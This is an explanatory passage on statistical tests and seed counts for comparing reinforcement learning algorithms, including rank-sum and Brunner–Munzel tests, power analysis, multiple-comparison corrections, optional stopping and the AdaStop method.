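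With the table's headings corrected, the rank-sum test had 77 per cent power at 10 runs per algorithm and 98 per cent at 20, while Welch's test had 64 and 84 per cent. Colas and colleagues wrote that 80 per cent power takes 10 to 15 runs for tests of means and 15 to 20 for tests of medians, but in the corrected table the rank-sum test needs fewer runs than Welch's. Their real scores therefore support the rank-sum test more strongly than their conclusion suggests.

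### Alternatives for skewed scores

Statisticians have found no test that works well for every distribution shape. In *Performance of five two-sample location tests for skewed distributions with unequal variances*, Fagerland and Sandvik (2009) simulated Student's, Welch's and rank-sum tests and the less familiar Yuen–Welch and Brunner–Munzel tests. They found that when scores are skewed and variances unequal, error rates and power depend on several interacting factors.

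The Brunner–Munzel test, like the rank-sum test, tests whether one algorithm wins more than half of the pairings, but it does not assume identical distributions under the null hypothesis. For AM-CF and CM-RL, the two search-training methods that illustrated the Wilcoxon tests, the researcher counts how many of the eight CM-RL runs each AM-CF run beats, which gives 4, 4, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8. The corresponding counts for the CM-RL runs are 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 4 and 7.

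AM-CF's share of wins is 49/64, or 0.766. The variances of the two sets of counts are 2.13 and 6.41, so the standard error of the share is √[(2.13 + 6.41)/8³] = 0.129. The statistic is (0.766 − 0.5)/0.129 = 2.06, with 11.2 degrees of freedom from the same kind of formula as in Welch's test. This gives p = 0.06, compared with 0.083 from the rank-sum test.

The Brunner–Munzel test largely corrects the rank-sum test's fault with C and D because it estimates the noise from each algorithm separately. It would still find a difference between the normal and log-normal distributions with equal medians, since one of them wins more often. It also fails when every run of one algorithm beats every run of the other, which happens easily with three to five runs. All the counts within each group are then equal, so the estimated variance is zero. *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies* suggests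 the test as an alternative to the rank-sum test but notes that few software packages offered it at the time. SciPy now includes it.

Yuen's test compares trimmed means, which leave out a fixed share of the highest and lowest scores in each group. In the three-group log-normal simulations in *Empirical Likelihood-Based ANOVA for Trimmed Means*, a version that trimmed 20 per cent from each end had false positive rates of 4.0 to 4.9 per cent with 20 to 100 values per group, compared with 5.9 to 7.3 per cent for Welch's test. But the trimmed mean of a skewed distribution differs from its mean, and trimming, like the IQM, can remove the failures that distinguish two algorithms.

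When scores form two clearly separate peaks, the researcher can count each algorithm's successful runs and compare the counts with Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of such a split if both algorithms had the same success rate. O'Keeffe did this for the equation-solving agents. The basic method succeeded on three of five seeds and the best new one on six of eight, which gives a p-value of about 1. No run scored between 0.10 and 0.27, so any cut-off in that range gives the same counts. The gene-therapy returns have no such gap, so the result could depend on the cut-off, and the researcher should set one before training.

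Counting successful seeds discards a lot of information. If the true success rates were 60 and 75 per cent, a test would need about 150 seeds per method for 80 per cent power, so O'Keeffe's suggested minimum of 20 is too low for a difference of this size.

The scores of successful runs can be worth reporting separately. O'Keeffe's basic method averaged 0.47 over its successful runs and the new method averaged 0.83, so the new method may improve the scores of successful runs more than it raises the chance of success. This comparison leaves out failed runs, so it answers a narrower question than a test on all runs.

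### Skew in paired differences

Paired tests depend on the distribution of the differences between paired scores. If some seeds make both algorithms fail by a similar amount, the failures cancel, and the differences can be close to normal even if both algorithms' scores have two peaks. Sharma's explanation of the tax simulations is that a shared seed leads both systems to the same fiscal regime, which would have this effect.

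If both algorithms fail equally often but on different seeds, the differences have long tails on both sides. The paired t-test then gives few false positives but can lose much of its power, because one extreme difference pulls t towards 1 or −1. The signed-rank test works better here because the differences are symmetric and an extreme one, however large, only gets the highest rank.

If only one algorithm fails, pairing does not remove the skew. In the example of A and B, with ten shared seeds that have no common effect, the paired t-test would wrongly favour A in about 31 per cent of experiments, almost as often as Welch's test. With 30 seeds, the rate falls to about 20 per cent. The signed-rank test would favour A in well over half of experiments with 30 seeds, because the differences are far from symmetric and A scores higher on most seeds.

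The runs that Bjorck and colleagues paired showed little sign of shared failures. Without evidence that two algorithms fail on the same seeds, it is safer to assume that pairing will not remove the effect of failures. Plotting the paired differences from earlier runs of similar algorithms is a quick way to check.

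## How many seeds a test needs

A sample of only a few runs can miss an algorithm's crashes. Even when scores are normally distributed, a test on a handful of runs will usually miss a real difference of moderate size. A power analysis, done before training, estimates how many runs a test needs to detect a difference of a given size.

### Deriving the number of runs

Suppose each algorithm has *n* runs, both sets of scores have standard deviation σ, and the true difference between the means is Δ. The observed difference varies around Δ with a standard error of σ√(2/*n*). In a two-sided test at the 0.05 level, the observed difference is significant when its absolute value exceeds z_α standard errors, where z_α is about 1.96.

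If the true difference equalled that threshold, the test would detect it only half the time, because half of all observed gaps fall below the true one. For 80 per cent power, the true difference must lie a further 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, since 80 per cent of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. This second number is z_β. The condition is therefore

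Δ = (z_α + z_β) × σ√(2/*n*),

and solving for *n* gives

*n* ≈ 2σ²(z_α + z_β)²/Δ².

For these values the formula comes to 15.7 divided by the square of the relative effect size, so halving the effect size quadruples the number of runs. A relative effect size of 2 needs about 4 runs per algorithm, a size of 1 needs 16, and a size of 0.5 needs 63.

These numbers are slightly too low because the formula treats σ as known, while the t-tests estimate it. One extra run per algorithm almost makes up for this. The table compares the formula with the power Colas and colleagues measured for Welch's test by simulating normal scores.

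| Relative effect size | Runs per algorithm | Power by the formula | Simulated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 89% | 77% |
| 1 | 5 | 35% | 27% |
| 1 | 20 | 89% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 71% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 94% | 94% |

Colas and colleagues recommend about 100 runs for an effect size of 0.5, 20 for a size of 1, and 5 to 10 for a size of 2. About 64 runs are enough for a size of 0.5, but they recommend 100 because they simulated no number between 50 and 100. They also write that five runs could reliably detect only an effect three to four times as large as SAC's lead over TD3, which had an effect size of 0.93. In their own tables, however, Welch's test with five runs had 77 to 81 per cent power for the three artificial distributions at an effect size of 2, a little over twice that lead.

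### What five pilot runs can tell

The formula requires a value for σ, which researchers often estimate from a pilot study, a small experiment run before the main one. Colas and colleagues showed in 2018 that a pilot of five runs gives an unreliable estimate. For normally distributed scores, the standard deviation of five runs is on average 6 per cent below the true one, and it varies from pilot to pilot by about a third of the true value. A pilot at the low end of that range would put σ at 60 per cent of its true value.

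In one example, a one-sided test needs 17 runs per algorithm to detect a relative effect size of 0.9 with 80 per cent power. If a pilot study overestimated the effect size and led a researcher to calculate 7 runs instead, the real power would be a little under 50 per cent.

Colas and colleagues attribute the error to smaller standard deviations, which they say reduce the degrees of freedom and so lower the threshold for t. That can't be right, because fewer degrees of freedom raise the threshold, and shrinking both standard deviations by the same factor leaves Welch's degrees of freedom unchanged. The number of runs is too low because it scales with σ², so a factor of 0.6 in σ becomes a factor of 0.36 in the number of runs.

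The pilot's sample variance is correct on average, but its distribution is skewed. About 59 per cent of five-run pilots underestimate the true variance, and a minority overestimate it by a lot, so most researchers who plan from such a pilot will train too few runs.

The 2018 paper recommends at least 20 pilot runs, then training more runs than the calculation requires. Twenty is already more than the 17 that the example needed. An approach that takes less compute is to combine five pilot runs of each algorithm into one estimate of σ, then multiply the calculated number of runs by 1.74. If the two algorithms have equal variances and normally distributed scores, the result is large enough four times out of five.

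Δ should be the smallest improvement that would matter to someone choosing between the algorithms, rather than the difference observed in the pilot. With five runs per algorithm and a true relative effect size of 1, the observed effect could easily be one standard error too low or too high, at 0.37 or 1.63. The formula would then give 116 or 6 runs, respectively.

### Seed counts in practice

*AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia et al., 2023) counted the runs in 18 papers from the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning that used MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robot-control tasks. Eleven papers used three to five runs per algorithm, and only three used more than ten.

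Five seeds is still a common choice. *CIG* (2026), an exploration paper, uses five seeds with the interquartile mean and stratified bootstrap intervals, and calls this the "community accepted way" of getting significant results. *CRAX*, whose fast simulator made it practical to run 20 seeds, found that the relative width of its intervals fell from about 90 per cent at two seeds to 40 at three and 22 at five. It concludes that using more than five seeds adds little on most tasks. But a t-interval is on average 42 per cent narrower with ten seeds than with five, and on three of *CRAX*'s tasks the relative width was still about 30 per cent at ten.

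The number of seeds needed depends as much on the type of claim as on the algorithm. For the paired comparison of networks with and without memory, Reveron-Fonseca calculated that 3 seeds would be enough to detect a gap of 20 percentage points in success rate, 11 to detect 10 points and 43 to detect 5. If the researcher recorded only whether each run had learned the task, detecting a 10-point gap in the share of successful seeds would take 93 seeds, and detecting a 5-point gap would take 369.

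Even 50 seeds leave considerable uncertainty about rare failures. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, when all 50 seeds of a method reached the later phase of the task, the 95 per cent interval for the chance that a new seed would do so had a lower bound of 92.9 per cent.

### Language models trained with reinforcement learning

Researchers commonly use three seeds when they train language models with reinforcement learning, because each run is expensive. *DAGent* (2026), a paper on agents that search the web to answer research questions, trains each of six variants with three seeds and reports standard deviations below 1.6 points for its own methods.

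Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, calculates how many seeds are needed to detect small gains. Verma's runs had a seed-to-seed standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. With 80 per cent power, the formula gives 16 seeds per method for a gain of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. One caption in the book gives three seeds as enough for a 5-point gain, but the table above it lists 16. In simulations by Colas and colleagues, Welch's test would detect a 5-point gain about 12 per cent of the time with three seeds and this spread.

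*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), on fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, gives similar numbers. It estimates that confirming its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per method, and that confirming a 3.2-point effect would take 40. Both figures imply a standard deviation of about 5 points. Variation between seeds was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe.

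Other projects report a much smaller spread. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained agents for machine-learning tasks and compared a new method, SPICE, with rewarding only the final outcome. On unfamiliar tasks, SPICE succeeded 48.0 per cent of the time and the outcome-only method 43.0 per cent, each with a standard deviation of 1.0 point over three seeds. The relative effect size is 5, and Welch's test gives p = 0.004. Detecting a 5-point gain can therefore take 3 seeds or 16, depending on σ. Three runs give only a rough estimate of σ, with a 95 per cent interval from about half the estimate to six times it.

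Three seeds can be enough to support one claim in a paper but not another. *QLPO* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method that shortens a model's answers by 30 to 70 per cent while preserving accuracy. A few runs can establish so large a reduction. The paper describes the few drops in accuracy on hard benchmarks as well within ordinary training variation, but this does not establish that accuracy is unchanged. A one-sided test would need about 13 runs per method to show that accuracy fell by less than one point, even if the standard deviation were only one point.

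Researchers can also reduce σ. Verma found that training with weights stored in a 4-bit format had about a third of the seed-to-seed standard deviation of training in the usual 16-bit format, which cut the number of seeds needed for one comparison from 56 to about 7. Using more test questions also reduces σ, because it lowers evaluation noise. As Verma stresses, the σ in the formula must be the spread between independent runs, not between checkpoints of one run.

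### What pairing saves

Pairing runs by seed multiplies the variance of the difference, and therefore the number of seeds needed, by about 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two algorithms' scores on the same seed. The table applies this factor to Verma's figures.

| Gain to detect | Correlation 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 11 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 points | 44 | 31 | 22 | 5 |
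| 2 points | 99 | 69 | 50 | 10 |

The paired t-test needs about two more seeds than these figures because it must estimate the standard deviation of the differences. This matters most in the last column, where it needs about 4, 7 and 12 seeds.

Correlations near 0.9 have appeared only between a system and a small modification of it. Sahu and Pandey's results suggest that sharing only the training seed produces a correlation of at most about 0.10, which would reduce the number of seeds needed from 99 to 89.

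### Several comparisons at once

Comparing an algorithm with several baselines, or on several tasks, gives more than one chance of a false positive. If ten independent tests each have a 5 per cent false positive rate and no real differences exist, the chance of at least one false positive, called the family-wise error rate, is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so at a threshold of 0.05, each of ten tests must reach p < 0.005. The chance of at least one false positive is then at most the sum of the tests' separate chances, 10 × 0.005 = 0.05, whether or not the tests are independent.

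Holm's method, which Meng and colleagues used for their six comparisons, gives the same protection as Bonferroni's correction and finds at least as many differences. It checks the p-values from smallest to largest and stops at the first one above its threshold. For four tests with p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.02 and 0.04, Bonferroni's threshold is 0.0125, so only the first difference is significant. Holm's thresholds are 0.05 divided by 4, 3, 2 and 1, or 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so all four differences are significant.

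Holm's method keeps the chance of wrongly rejecting at least one null hypothesis to at most 0.05. If *m* of the null hypotheses are true, all *m* still remain when the method first wrongly rejects one, so the threshold at that step is at most 0.05/*m*. The chance that any of the *m* has a p-value that small is at most *m* × 0.05/*m*, or 0.05.

Correcting for ten comparisons with Bonferroni's method raises z_α from 1.96 to 2.81, so the formula requires 70 per cent more runs. Detecting a 5-point gain in Verma's setting would then take 27 seeds per method instead of 16.

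Researchers also have to decide which tests to correct together. *Probe with Participation Trophies* applies Holm's method within seven families of 10 to 150 tests, then over all 290. The smallest of 290 p-values must be below about 0.00017 to stay significant, which a sign-flip test can't reach with fewer than 14 matched seeds. The paper's largest comparisons use 32 seeds.

Testing every point on a learning curve is another case of multiple comparisons. Colas and colleagues suggest declaring one algorithm better if, say, at least 50 of the last 100 points differ significantly, with a threshold of 0.025 for each point. If the algorithms don't differ, the expected number of false positives is 2.5. The chance of 50 or more cannot exceed 2.5/50, or 0.05, however strongly neighbouring points are correlated.

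### Choosing seeds, and adding them

Every test in the earlier sections assumes that the scores are a fair sample of what the algorithm produces, and reporting only the best runs breaks this assumption. If scores are normal, the mean of the best five of ten runs is on average 0.74 standard deviations above the algorithm's true mean. Selecting runs this way for only one of two identical algorithms would make them appear to differ by almost as much as SAC and TD3. More runs make the problem worse. A t-test comparing the best 50 of 100 runs with 50 ordinary runs of an identical algorithm would almost always give a significant difference.

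Seed selection can also be subtle. *AdaC-GRPO* (2026), on training a model to solve visual Sudoku puzzles, bases its headline result on the seed with the highest total accuracy of the three, 0.586 against 0.579 and 0.581. These gaps are much smaller than the 0.176 lead on the hardest group of puzzles, so the conclusion would probably hold with either of the other seeds. Cao and colleagues had a similar pattern with a much smaller lead. Reporting the mean over all seeds avoids having to choose one.

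Adding runs until p falls below 0.05 raises the false positive rate. Suppose two algorithms are identical, and a researcher tests them after five runs each, then after every five more runs up to 30, stopping at the first significant result. Each test has a 5 per cent false positive rate, but the chance that at least one of the six is significant is about 15 per cent. With no limit on the number of runs, the researcher would eventually get a significant result. *AnyRank* (2026), on ranking robot policies, describes stopping this way without correcting for the repeated tests as the source of many common forms of p-hacking, the practice of adjusting an analysis until it gives a small p-value.

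Adding seeds inflates the false positive rate only if the test is repeated along the way. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared a model trained on an answer key written by a language model with one trained on a complete key. It started with three seeds per model and added three more because a rank test on three against three cannot reach significance. Testing early could therefore not have produced a false positive, and a test on all six has its usual false positive rate. Every run with the complete key scored at least 0.90, and no run with the other key exceeded 0.77.

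### AdaStop: adding runs in stages

Mathieu and colleagues designed AdaStop, a permutation test that lets a researcher check the results several times without raising the false positive rate.

1. Before training, the researcher fixes the number of runs per stage, the maximum number of stages and the overall false positive rate. In the main experiments these were 5 runs, 6 stages and 0.05, so each algorithm had at most 30 runs.
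2. The researcher trains both algorithms five times and takes the absolute difference between the two sums of scores.
3. The program swaps the algorithm labels in every possible way, or in 10,000 random ways if there are too many, and recalculates the difference each time. It then sets a boundary that at most 0.05/6 of these relabelled differences exceed.
4. If the observed difference is above the boundary, the researcher stops and concludes that the algorithms differ. Otherwise, each algorithm gets five more runs.
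5. At later stages, the program uses all the scores so far and swaps labels only within each stage. It sets aside any relabelling that would have crossed an earlier boundary, because that experiment would already have stopped. The new boundary keeps the total share of relabellings that cross at any stage so far within the allowance, which grows by 0.05/6 per stage.
6. If no boundary is crossed by the sixth stage, the researcher stops without having found a difference.

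The first stage compares five runs of each algorithm, and there are 126 distinct ways to split the ten scores into two groups of five. The significance threshold at this stage is 0.05/6, and 0.05/6 of 126 is just over 1, so only the most extreme split can cross the boundary. The researcher can therefore stop after five runs only if every run of one algorithm beats every run of the other.

With more than two algorithms, AdaStop uses the largest difference among the comparisons. If that difference crosses the boundary, AdaStop marks the pair as different, removes it and repeats the test on the remaining pairs. Only the undecided comparisons need more runs. Like Holm's method, this controls the family-wise error rate, and it also accounts for the correlation between comparisons that share an algorithm.

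The guarantee comes from the relabelling. If two algorithms have identical score distributions, the real labels are no more likely than any others to give a result that crosses a boundary, so the false positive rate is at most 0.05 for any number of runs. Mathieu and colleagues also prove this for comparisons of more than two algorithms. For algorithms with equal means but different distributions, they prove only that the rate approaches 0.05 as the stages get larger.

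The gap between the two guarantees is large in small samples. Mathieu and colleagues simulated five stages of five runs, comparing a normal distribution with one that had two equal peaks and the same mean. The test found a difference in up to about 10 per cent of experiments. When about one in ten of one algorithm's runs was very good and the means were still equal, the rate reached 20 per cent, which they consider acceptable for such a difficult case. By symmetry, an algorithm that fails badly in one run out of ten would give the same rate, and such failures are common in reinforcement learning.

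AdaStop saves runs when the difference between algorithms is fairly large. On the published SAC and TD3 scores for Half-Cheetah, with at most five stages of four runs, it had 82 per cent power and needed 12 runs per algorithm on average, while Welch's test needed about 15 for 80 per cent power. This setting allows 20 runs in total, but Mathieu and colleagues advise allowing at least 30.

They then compared PPO, SAC, DDPG and TRPO on five MuJoCo tasks. On Half-Cheetah, five runs were enough to separate SAC from the other three. The comparisons that used all 30 runs were those that found no difference, so close comparisons still need the full budget of runs. A shortcut that stops early on such pairs settled every comparison on the Walker task after ten runs, but it has no proven guarantee. According to the paper's text, SAC beat every other algorithm on every task, but in one of its charts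 SAC and PPO are equal on Hopper after 30 runs. Each algorithm also came from a different software library, so the results rank particular implementations.

Researchers have developed similar methods for evaluating finished models. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) gives a method for deciding when to stop testing two robot policies against each other, and *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) does the same for language models on benchmarks. Both methods reduce the number of evaluation trials, but not the number of training runs needed to support a claim about an algorithm.

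### Whether rigorous benchmarks are affordable

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most researchers cannot do enough runs for a reliable benchmark. They ran each of eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small, classic tasks, some 37 million runs in all, and treated the results as the algorithms' true performance. They then drew 1,000 artificial experiments from these runs at each of several sample sizes, computed bootstrap intervals for each algorithm's average performance over the tasks, and checked how often the intervals missed the true average.

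With every task weighted equally, the intervals were reliable only above about 100 seeds per combination of algorithm and task. A second scheme set the weights so that no algorithm could come first merely because the weights favoured it. Its intervals were wider and so were reliable with fewer seeds, but finding the best algorithm could take 1,000 seeds or more unless one clearly dominated. Since many well-known papers used one, three or five seeds, Jordan and colleagues estimate that reliable intervals alone would take at least 20 to 50 times as much computation. They consider this impractical for tasks on which one run takes hours.

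They propose putting more effort into "scientific testing", their term for controlled experiments on how an algorithm works. In a survey of 144 empirical papers from NeurIPS 2022, 91 per cent contained benchmark comparisons and 35 per cent contained such experiments. Their example uses a small grid world to test whether exploration methods improve an agent's decisions everywhere or only in the places it often visits. Methods that restart the agent in rarely visited places improved its decisions over more of the grid.

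The largest seed counts depend partly on how Jordan and colleagues defined success. They counted an algorithm as possibly the best if its interval overlapped the leader's, and they widened the intervals to allow for all 112 combinations of algorithm and task. Requiring two intervals not to overlap takes about 1.7 times as many runs as testing the difference directly. Comparing one new algorithm with one baseline is easier and needs fewer seeds. Jordan and colleagues also found that algorithms were easier to rank when their performance differed more, and that adding tasks reduced the uncertainty.

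Faster simulators weaken Jordan and colleagues' argument about compute. *CRAX* does not discuss that argument, but it trained its baselines on 20 seeds for each of eight robot tasks, at 500 million steps per run. Twenty seeds are enough to detect a relative effect size of 1 on a single task, but not one of 0.5. AdaStop saves compute by using few runs when the difference between algorithms is obvious. Neither faster simulators nor AdaStop helps much when two algorithms are nearly equal and each run takes days on large machines, as in much language-model research.

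Jordan and colleagues would keep benchmarks as checks that an idea still works outside a controlled setting, but would base weaker claims on them. They concede that scientific testing does not guarantee an easier statistical problem, and their own experiments used 100 runs per condition. For systems that a researcher can train only once, they suggest pausing the run, trying each exploration method briefly from the same saved state, and measuring the progress. This gives a paired comparison for a fraction of the compute, but the result applies only to that training run.
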